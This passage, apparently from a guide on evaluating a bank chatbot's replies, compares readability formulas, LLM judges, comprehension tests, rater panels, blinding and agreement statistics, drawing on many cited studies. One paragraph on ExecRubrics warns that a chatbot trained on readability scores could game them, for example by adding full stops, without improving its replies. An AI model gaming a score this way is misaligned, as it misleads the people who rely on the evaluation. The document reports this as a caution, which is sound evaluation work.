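Belem and colleagues made a broader comparison, using five collections of texts labeled for difficulty. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs that the score and the labels put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the score and the labels agree on three out of four pairs.

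The table shows some of the results, with the signs adjusted so that a positive number always means agreement about difficulty. ReadMe++ is a model trained on sentences rated on a six-point scale for language learners. The LLM judge is Llama 3.3, which had to classify each text as elementary, high school or graduate level.

| Texts | Word count | Flesch-Kincaid grade | ReadMe++ | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
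| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Excerpts from books and articles | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Explanations by humans | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| School science material | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The LLM judge did best on four of the five collections and nearly matched the best result on the fifth. Results for the Flesch-Kincaid grade ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, so a measure that does well on one kind of text may not do well on another. Not all of the labels record readers' opinions, though. The scientific summaries are labelled with the level the science writer was aiming for, and the school material with the grade of the intended pupils.

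For GPT-4's explanations, word count alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the levels people assigned, higher than the Flesch-Kincaid grade and nearly as high as the LLM judge. People tended to assign longer explanations to a higher level, perhaps because those went into more detail. For explanations written by humans, the correlation with word count was only 0.15. Much of a readability score's apparent success on chatbot replies may therefore come from length. Anyone validating such a score should also calculate the correlation for word count and check whether the score still works on replies of similar length.

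Belem and colleagues also read the reasons people gave for 90 of their labels. The most common reason was wording, which the formulas try to measure. But people also mentioned examples and analogies, and whether a topic belongs in a school or university course.

The names of ready-made scores can mislead. The comparison included trained models for "readability" and "professionalism". On the two sets of explanations, the professionalism model had a tau of 0.51 and 0.67 with the difficulty labels, while the readability model had a tau of 0.00 on both. The readability model rates how clear and coherent the writing is, and it probably gave most of the explanations the same score because nearly all of them were clear. The professionalism model rates how much expertise a reader needs, which is close to what the labels record. In the bank, professionalism means suitability for a formal letter, so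 this model would not be useful for scoring that dimension.

LLMs could already judge readability fairly well by the time of GPT-4. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) had the model rate the readability of 4,724 excerpts on a scale from 1 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.76 with an index built from teachers' judgments of which of two excerpts was easier. Two random halves of the teachers' judgments correlated at only 0.63 with each other, but each half is noisier than the full index because it contains fewer judgments, so the higher correlation doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than the teachers.

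GPT-4 also rewrote 100 of the excerpts to make them easier or harder, and 59 people rated the results from 1 to 5. The easier versions averaged 4.48, the originals 3.97 and the harder versions 2.50. So people noticed the changes, but the study did not test whether they understood the easier versions better.

Language models don't always measure readability better than formulas. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) cites an experiment by Grossman and Chen that tested ten open models on fourteen datasets. The models beat the best formula on only six. The prompt may partly explain this. When Thieffry and Martinc deleted the definitions of the readability levels from the prompt, one model's average correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Adding one example text for each level improved the results. They used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, so a leading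 model may depend less on definitions and examples.

More worryingly, LLM judges may give higher scores to prose written by language models. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) covers abstracts from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, between 1987 and 2024. By every formula, the abstracts became harder to read. Readability scores from six LLM judges stayed roughly steady until 2022, then rose sharply just as AI writing assistants became available. The paper attributes this to the judges rewarding smooth prose and giving too little weight to hard words and long sentences. Only readers could settle which measure is right, but a bank whose replies all come from a language model should take the possible bias seriously.

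### Testing what people understand

A rating records how easy a text felt to read. People can feel they have understood a reply and still do the wrong thing. A comprehension question with a right answer can reveal this misunderstanding.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system, built from Google's Gemini models, that rewrites difficult texts in simpler language while trying to keep all the information. The trial had 4,563 participants and used 31 short texts from six areas: biomedical papers from the PubMed database, biology, law, finance, literature/philosophy, and aerospace/computer science. Each participant read texts from only one area, and the researchers excluded anyone with a background in that area.

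The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the original texts, the simplified ones or both. They also randomized whether participants could look back at the text while answering. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer. After each text, they rated how easy it had been to answer the questions, given their understanding of the text. This ease question was a simplified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental effort. The researchers scored both ratings from −2 to 2.

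Among participants who could look back, the simplified texts had these effects:

| Measure | Change with simplified texts |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, all areas | +3.9 points (from 44.3% to 48.2%) |
| Correct answers, PubMed | +14.6 points |
| Correct answers, finance | +5.5 points |
| Correct answers, aerospace and computer science | +3.8 points |
| Correct answers, law | +3.5 points |
| Ease, from −2 to 2 | +0.33 |
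| Confidence, from −2 to 2 | +0.24 |

The overall gain in correct answers is small and somewhat uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.3 points. Some correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked one of the five options at random, about 30% knew it after reading the original and 35% after reading the simplified text. Participants who couldn't look back at the text got fewer answers right, but simplification helped them about as much.

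The PubMed result is more impressive. The biggest gain on any single question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. The simplified text replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly" and explained terms such as emphysema and fibrosis.

Ease and confidence rose in most areas, including some where accuracy improved only modestly. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a gain in confidence is a poor proxy for a gain in comprehension. For the bank, a reply that makes customers more confident but no more likely to be right could be worse than one that leaves them in doubt, because a customer in doubt might phone the bank.

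Ratings can also fail to show which writer's text readers understand better. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which readers understood summaries by humans better than summaries by language models but rated the two about equally. If the bank relied on ratings alone, it might miss a similar difference in comprehension between two versions of its chatbot.

Comprehension tests also have weaknesses. Some people know the answer before they read the text, and others find it by looking for matching words. The participants in the Gemini trial had no personal need to understand the texts, and some may have rushed to get paid. Participants also did worse on some questions when the text had been simplified, either by chance or because the rewriting had distorted the meaning.

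In the trial's pilot studies, long texts turned the task into a search for the right passage, so the researchers shortened them. They also dropped open questions because many of the answers were too brief to judge. They then wrote the multiple-choice questions without seeing the simplified versions, which kept them from favouring the new wording. Chan and colleagues had a language model draft ten questions for each medical abstract, and medical annotators chose four about the study's purpose and findings. A bank could use the same method, with staff choosing the questions about what the customer has to do.

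### Reading levels as targets

Many health organisations want patient information written at about a sixth-grade reading level, and some allow up to eighth grade. Researchers now apply these targets to chatbot replies. In *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, Gong, Na and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease. The chatbots' average Flesch-Kincaid grades ranged from 6.7 to 8.5, so none met the sixth-grade target. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, Polat, Koncalıoğlu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 17 questions about knee pain. Median grades on two other formulas, the Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog indices, ranged from 12.5 to 17.3, far above the eighth-grade limit.

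Whether a chatbot's replies meet a reading-grade limit can depend on the formula. In the study by Gong and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies were at grade 6.8 by Flesch-Kincaid and 10.6 by Coleman-Liau, so a hospital with an eighth-grade limit would reject them only if it used Coleman-Liau. Rankings can also change with the formula. In the study by Polat and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote the second-easiest replies by Gunning Fog and the hardest by Coleman-Liau.

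Doctors also miss the target, with their answers averaging a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.5 in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026). A chatbot that writes at grade 8 may therefore be an improvement on what patients usually get, even though it misses the official target too.

Researchers differ in how much they infer from the grades. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026), a study of chatbots that give maternity advice, treats low grades as evidence that expectant mothers can easily understand the replies. Gong and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that nobody had checked the formulas against what parents understood and calling for tests with users. They also found 10 potentially unsafe replies among the 100. Five were about the vaccine, which protects against only one of the viruses that cause the disease, so an easily read sentence like "The vaccine will protect your child" is false for the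 other viruses.

Combining several formulas doesn't solve the problem. The readability score in *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how stable models' answers are, averages Reading Ease, the Flesch-Kincaid grade and reply length. Both Flesch formulas use only sentence length and syllables per word, so two thirds of the score comes from those two measures. The remaining third penalises very long replies, even when the extra words explain something.

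*ExecRubrics* sets different readability targets for laypeople and professionals. Its program, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for health questions, searches each question for clues about who is asking. For a layperson, a reply that misses the full four points still earns 2.5 if its Reading Ease is at least 30 or its grade is at most 12, and otherwise earns 1. For a professional, such as someone who writes "as a nurse", a reply earns four points if its Reading Ease is at most 50 or its grade is at least 10, and 2.5 if it is easier than that. Reply A would earn 1 point with a layperson and 4 with a professional, while reply C would earn 4 and 2.5 respectively.

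Taking account of the reader is a good idea. *Know Your Audience* (2024) found that simpler summaries of scientific papers were much easier to read for people new to the topic, but hardly any easier for people who knew it well. That is a reason to give simple replies to experts no extra credit, but the program deducts points for them, even though a busy nurse might well prefer a reply in the style of C.

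The program also easily misclassifies the person asking. It treats the words "what is" as a sign of a layperson, and it checks for laypeople before professionals. If a user asks "As a nurse, what is the maximum dose?", the program therefore rewards a reply written for laypeople.

On pairs of replies from HealthBench, the whole rubric gave the better reply a higher score only 42% of the time, counting ties as failures. Reading level accounts for 4 of the rubric's 100 points, so this result is weak evidence about the reading-level rule. *ExecRubrics* also warns that a chatbot trained on such scores could learn to satisfy the rules without improving its replies. It could do this by adding full stops, for example. Training for readability can also make replies less accurate.

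### Choosing a method

A formula is good enough for finding extreme cases and trends among many similar replies. The bank could run one every night and have somebody read the replies above grade 12. It could also watch the average, and investigate if an update to the chatbot raised it from grade 5 to grade 8. To compare averages over time, the bank has to keep using the same formula and software.

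Formulas can also show whether a chatbot adapts its language to the reader. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) used several formulas to test whether models simplify medical explanations for people with less education. Claude's explanations for people who had not gone beyond high school were at about grade 6.8, lower than for people with more education. This shows that the model changed its style, but not that patients could follow the explanations.

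The bank needs human raters when replies have similar grades, or when they differ in the explanation, the order of the steps or the use of words that only some customers know. An LLM judge can do much of the raters' work once the bank has compared its scores with theirs.

Comprehension questions are worth the expense when a misunderstanding could cost people money or harm their health. To compare replies A and C, the bank could recruit people who don't work in banking and show each person one of the two replies at random. It could then ask why the payment failed, what the customer should do first and what to do if that doesn't work. The wrong options should be mistakes real customers might make. For the question about the first step, one wrong option could be "Wait for the bank to finish its check", since reply A doesn't say who has to do the verifying.

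Smaller differences take more people to detect. If 60% of people answer a question correctly after reading A and 75% after reading C, the bank would need about 150 people per reply, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference as small as the overall one in the Gemini trial, it would need about 2,600 per reply. The bank can't do this for every reply, but it could test a few important ones and see whether the replies people misunderstand also have low readability scores.

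## Choosing and preparing the human raters

Unlike a comprehension question, a rating for professionalism has no single right answer, so the score depends on who gives it. Suppose the staff who write the bank's letters give reply C a 4 for professionalism and a group of customers gives it a 5. Both scores can be right, because the staff judge how close the wording comes to the bank's own letters, while the customers judge how it comes across to the people who receive it. The bank should therefore include the choice of panel in the written definition of the score, such as "professionalism, as judged by staff who write letters to customers".

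### The case for experts and the case for users

Experts are the better choice when a judgement requires knowledge that users lack. Under the bank's rubric, raters judge whether the wording would suit a formal letter from the bank, and few customers have read enough of those letters to know. Experts also catch errors that users can't see, such as directions to a menu that doesn't exist.

That same knowledge makes clerks worse judges of user-friendliness. A clerk who works with the app every day reads "confirm that the payment was yours" in reply C, pictures the right button and doesn't notice that a customer wouldn't know which one to press. Readability has the same problem, because it is defined for a reader who knows nothing about banking. A clerk can try to imagine being that reader, but the score is then a guess about someone else's experience.

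The two groups may also understand a dimension differently. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, cite research on how people define a doctor's empathy. Laypeople tended to think of the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians gave more weight to their own feelings. Good anchors can narrow this difference but probably won't remove it.

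The bank could have staff score professionalism and customers score readability and user-friendliness. Staff could also answer a separate yes/no question on whether the steps are correct. Both panels should score some of the same replies on every dimension. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) likewise had lay raters and clinically trained raters apply versions of one rubric to the same 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. If the bank's two panels agree on a dimension, it can use whichever is easier to recruit.

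### One judge, two panels

The most striking evidence that the panel matters comes from summaries of news articles. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 articles. Raters scored each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence, meaning that the sentences build on one another
- consistency, meaning that the article supports every statement
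- fluency, meaning that each sentence is well formed
- relevance, meaning that the summary picks out what is important

Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, score each summary. The crowdworkers needed a good record on the platform and had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Three experts who had written about summarisation scored the same summaries under the same instructions. The two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

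One summary contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since the sentence was broken but the facts were right. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) showed how this affects the validation of an LLM judge. Narayanan had a language model score all 1,600 summaries once, then correlated its scores with each panel's averages. The last column compares the two human panels with each other.

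| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A developer with only the expert scores would call this judge promising. A developer with only the crowd scores would throw it away.

Random clicking by the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap, because random scores would not agree with each other. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and by the usual estimates both panels' averages are reliable. The judge's limits don't explain the gap either, since the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. When Narayanan replaced the smallest model with one 64 times larger, the mean correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation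 with the crowd stayed near 0.04.

It is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. Their scores varied somewhat with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were no use for ranking systems. Narayanan does not identify the cause and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The experts also followed a different procedure, with a second round in which they could see each other's scores. A clerical error could produce much the same pattern, for example if the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right article, and checking how well the crowdworkers agree would not reveal it.

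The claim that a judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless the reader also knows who the humans were, how many scored each reply, what instructions they had and whether they conferred. If a supplier offers the bank a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of readability, the bank should ask whether the raters were customers or linguists, even if the panel's reliability is high.

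The gap is smaller for chatbot replies. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a collection in which two crowdworkers and two experts had compared the same pairs of replies. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the crowdworkers and experts still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

The six models in the collection still ranked identically under both panels, because most of the reversals cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. The bank might therefore get the same answer from either panel when choosing between two very different chatbots, but it needs the right panel to check an LLM judge reply by reply.

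LLM judges may match crowd raters more often than they match experts. The three that Jha tested did so by about 4 to 7 percentage points, though the result for news summaries was the reverse.

### Parents and physicians, students and analysts

A hospital study shows how to divide rating criteria between panels. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, had GPT-4o mini summarise the notes of 50 children in intensive care for heart problems. The raters were ten parents of heart patients and eight heart specialists, and two from each group rated each summary from 1 to 4. Only the parents rated readability, only the specialists rated accuracy and completeness, and both groups rated helpfulness.

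The parents' mean ratings on three questions about helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36. The physicians averaged 2.97 when asked how helpful the summary would be for the patient's family, so they underestimated the parents' ratings. They also averaged only 2.96 on whether the summary could stand without revision, which the parents could hardly have judged. A hospital that asked only one of the panels would have missed either the summaries' value to families or the need to correct them.

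The difference in helpfulness is modest, and the questions were not identical. The parents also read about other people's children, and because some came from an advocacy group, they may have been better informed than most. They gave readability a mean of 3.36, although the summaries were at grade 10.6, well above the sixth-to-eighth-grade level in the prompt. Parents with less schooling might have scored readability lower.

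In an older finance study, the choice of raters reversed the result. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Turing Test*, compared investment analyses by GPT-4 with reports by professional analysts. The raters were eight students with a background in finance, labelled amateurs in the study, and five people with more than five years in the industry. They scored the texts from 1 to 5.

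| Quality | Amateurs: GPT-4 | Amateurs: analysts | Experts: GPT-4 | Experts: analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 4.13 | 3.22 | 2.80 | 3.48 |
| Logical | 4.02 | 3.30 | 3.04 | 3.61 |
| Useful | 4.06 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 3.65 |

The amateurs preferred GPT-4 on every quality in the table, while the experts preferred the analysts. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how experts would rate a current model. The experts also agreed only weakly about usefulness, so their average combines quite different opinions. But a company writing for professional investors would have wrongly chosen GPT-4 over the analysts if it had hired students as raters.

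Experts and users can agree on one dimension and differ on another. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three doctors and three patients to rate answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete than those in a book written mainly by doctors, but only the patients saw a difference in empathy. The researchers say the patients favoured the book, although the paper's overall averages lean slightly towards ChatGPT. A bank whose panels agree on one dimension should therefore still check the others.

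### Hiding who wrote the reply

Knowing who wrote a reply may affect how raters score it. Blinding means hiding the source from them. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) blinded the raters in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, a well-known comparison of ChatGPT with doctors. They gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on the online forum Reddit. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers, which appeared in random order as "response 1" and "response 2", with revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed.

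The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of their evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But the blinding was weak. The raters were among the paper's authors, so they knew a chatbot had written one answer in every pair, and the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words while the doctors' averaged 52.

Ruben and colleagues repeated the comparison with 65 of the questions and separated the real author from the supposed one. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them that a physician had written it and others that a chatbot had, whether or not this was true. These were the mean ratings for empathy:

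| Real author | Raters believed it was a physician | Raters believed it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling replies as written by a physician raised ChatGPT's score by 0.35 and the physicians' by 0.25. When both had the same label, ChatGPT still led by about one point. With truthful labels, the lead would have been 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72, so a study that openly named the authors would have understated ChatGPT's lead by more than a quarter. Ratings of trust, quality and liking followed the same pattern.

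The size of the label effect is a little uncertain. The researchers kept only people who passed certain checks, including correctly identifying the author they had been given, and about twice as many people remained in the groups with the physician label as in the others. If the checks removed different sorts of people from each group, that could explain part of the effect.

In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four comparisons and found that language models had a large advantage in empathy. They list raters' knowledge of the source as a possible bias. If those raters behaved like the participants in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, knowing the source would have reduced the models' advantage.

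LLM judges need blinding too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between literary passages picked AI-written ones 13.7 percentage points more often when the label named a human author. Language models given the same task also favoured passages labelled as human-written.

Removing source labels may not stop raters from recognising a chatbot's answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared chatbot and physician answers to questions about medicines, three evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. Shortening the chatbot's answers to match would change what the raters are supposed to judge.

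After all the scoring is done, the bank can ask raters who they think wrote each reply. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked. A link between guesses and scores is harder to interpret. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tend to credit unlabelled pictures they like to human artists, so raters may guess that a human wrote a reply because they rated it highly, rather than rate it highly because they thought a human wrote it.

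Blinding the raters suits a comparison, such as one between the chatbot and the bank's clerks. If the bank wants to learn how customers will experience the chatbot, it should tell every rater that a chatbot wrote the replies, because customers will know that too.

### From the sample to the raw scores

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a good description of how they prepared their raters in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a September study of chatbot advice on painful nerve damage from diabetes. They put 60 questions to five chatbots, and five pain specialists (four doctors and a nurse) scored the 300 replies.

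The first step is to draw the sample of replies. Gu and colleagues kept the first complete reply to every question, however poor, so that nobody could pick only the better ones. Their raters judged 28 of the 300 replies unsafe. At that rate, a random sample of 50 replies would contain about five unsafe ones, too few to show whether raters can recognise them.

The bank should therefore add replies it suspects are poor, such as those after which the customer repeated the question or phoned. It should mark these additions and exclude them when estimating the chatbot's average quality. The sample also needs uneven replies like A and B.

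The next step is to pilot the rubric with people like the final raters. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, describe a rubric for medical AI that 23 experts revised over three rounds. Fifteen clinicians then tried it on 250 items and wrote 4,010 comments. Depending on the task, two raters gave the same score on the four-point scale 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. Some of that rise comes simply from having fewer options, but it also suggests that raters often agreed that a reply was good and differed over how good. That is a reason to define the scale points more clearly or use fewer of them.

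Once the rubric is stable, the raters practise on shared examples. Gu and colleagues gave all five specialists the same 25 replies, which the chatbots had written to five questions outside the final set. Each specialist scored the replies alone, and the group then met to discuss the differences, concentrating on the hardest distinctions, such as when an incomplete answer becomes a dangerous one. The researchers excluded the practice scores from the results.

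The specialists agreed closely in the real scoring, with coefficients of about 0.87 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study had no untrained group, so the training may explain only part of this. The specialists' shared profession may also have helped, as may the rubric, which broke some judgements into small, explicit items.

A panel of customers needs lighter training. They have to learn how to use the form and what the anchors mean, but if a trainer explains what "a new country" refers to in reply C, their readability scores will no longer reflect how hard that phrase is to understand. The practice replies should therefore cover different subjects from the replies the customers will score, and the discussion should be about the scale. If one customer finds a practice sentence hard and another does not, both scores can stand.

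Before the real scoring, someone who is not a rater prepares the replies. In the diabetes study, this person removed names and logos, gave every reply a code and put the replies in random order. Random order matters because a mediocre reply looks better after a terrible one, and because raters tire. Giving each rater a different order keeps these effects from falling on the same replies every time.

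Each rater then scores alone. The bank should plan for several raters per reply. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), in which outsiders rated conversations about film recommendations, warns that a single rating may not be enough, especially for social qualities.

The raters discuss their scores last. Gu and colleagues locked the independent scores, calculated agreement from them, and only then held a meeting to settle the differences. This order matters because seeing other people's scores can raise agreement. In the second round of *SummEval*, experts rechecked scores that were far from their colleagues' and could see what the others had given. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The second round may well have corrected real mistakes, but the higher figure doesn't show how well three people agree when they work alone. The bank can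 use the discussed scores as its final standard, as long as it reports agreement between the independent scores.

It should also keep every raw score, not just the averages, with a code for the rater, the panel, the round and the reply's position in the order. Narayanan examined 13 collections of ratings and found that only *SummEval* allowed two panels to be compared item by item. Some of the others contained only merged scores or left out the raters' identities.

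## Measuring how far raters agree

The bank can use independent raw scores to calculate how closely its raters agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of replies to which two raters give the same score. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs whose scores match. Some matches occur by chance, and the number depends on the replies.

### Two samples with 90% agreement

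Suppose two raters pass or fail replies for professionalism in two samples of 100. Nearly all the replies in the first sample are good, and about half of those in the second are bad.

| | Mostly good replies | Mixed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass the reply | 90 | 45 |
| Only rater 1 passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater 2 passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters fail it | 0 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
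| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with what would happen if each rater gave out the same number of passes and fails at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the mostly good sample, each rater passes 95 replies. By chance, they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the replies and both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for a total of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In the mixed sample, each rater passes 50 replies, so chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

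Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses the mostly good sample as one of 14 examples for comparing agreement measures.

Each rater failed five replies, but they had none of these in common. The bank therefore has no evidence yet that the raters can catch unprofessional replies, though five fails each is too few to be much evidence that they can't. If the raters had agreed on two of those fails, kappa would have been 0.37. The same change in the mixed sample would only raise kappa from 0.80 to 0.88.

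Kappa can still be high when bad replies are rare, if the raters pick out the same ones. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians judge 252 chatbot replies about diabetic kidney disease. A majority of the clinicians judged only 12% of the replies unsafe, yet kappa was 0.854. By a rough calculation, this means that pairs of clinicians agreed on about 97% of the replies.

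That figure is a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for two or more raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that match, and its chance agreement comes from how often the whole panel uses each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that the paradox affects this version too.

### Why AC1 does not settle the matter

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on replies they find hard to judge, and that a sample with very few fails probably contains few such replies. For pass/fail scores, chance agreement is then 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of passes.

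In the mostly good sample this comes to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. In the mixed sample chance agreement is 0.50, the same as for kappa, and AC1 is 0.80. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify at random.

Because of that limit, AC1 can be high even when raters agree no more often than they would by chance. Two raters who each passed 95% of replies at random, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time on average. Their AC1 would be 0.895, slightly higher than that of the raters in the table. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give a more extreme example. Two raters each pass 90% of the items and never fail the same one, which is the lowest agreement possible at that pass rate. AC1 is still 0.76, while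 kappa is −0.11.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, B, which compares the squared counts of matching verdicts with what the raters' totals allow. But B is about 0.90 both for the mostly good sample and for the two raters who don't read the replies. No formula can fix this, because the sample contains hardly any information about whether the raters can recognise a bad reply.

Separate percentages for passes and fails are more informative. In the mostly good sample, the raters gave 190 passes in total, of which 180 (95%) matched, and ten fails, none of which matched. In the mixed sample, 90% of the passes and 90% of the fails matched. The bank can then see that it needs to test the raters on more bad replies.

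### Agreement on a scale

A score from 1 to 5 allows near misses. In the next example, rater 1 gives four replies the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 for readability, and rater 2 gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rater 2 is always exactly one point stricter. Different statistics give very different results for these eight scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
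| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, for equally spaced scores | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 |

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more heavily. With linear weights, the penalty is the size of the gap, and with quadratic weights it is the square of the gap. The formula is:

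weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The chance penalty is an average over all 16 pairs of one score from rater 1 and one from rater 2. With linear weights it is the average gap, 1.5, and with quadratic weights it is the average squared gap, 3.5. The observed gap is always 1, so the observed penalty is 1 with either set of weights. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71 with quadratic weights. A published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which weights they used.

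Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it pools all the raters' scores to calculate the expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters and for unordered categories, ordered ratings or measurements. It also allows missing scores, which is useful if some customers on the panel score only half the replies. But Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the single figure does not separate a consistently strict rater from an erratic one.

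The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can help separate them. It divides the variance (the spread of the scores, in squared points) into parts. One part comes from real differences between replies, one from differences in severity between raters, and the rest from everything else, which statisticians call noise. There are two main versions:

absolute-agreement ICC = replies ÷ (replies + severity + noise)

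consistency ICC = replies ÷ (replies + noise)

In the example, the variance between replies is 1.67 and the variance in severity is 0.5. There is no noise, because rater 2 is always exactly one point lower. The absolute-agreement ICC is therefore 1.67 ÷ 2.17 = 0.77, while the consistency ICC is 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1.

The bank should choose the version that matches how it will use the scores. If it rejects every reply below 3, absolute agreement matters, because rater 1 would reject one of the four replies and rater 2 would reject two. If it only wants to know which replies are easier to read, and every rater scores every reply, consistency is enough. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when raters differ in severity, because the gap between the two shows how large that difference is, whereas ordinary correlation would not show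 it at all.

Most choices among these statistics follow from the kind of score and the number of raters:

| Scores | Two raters | Three or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | ICC or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any of these, with scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

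An ICC assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of a rating scale. Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores that avoids this assumption. The ICC is still useful for the bank's 1-to-5 scores because the bank can also use it to estimate how many raters it needs.

### When the replies are too similar

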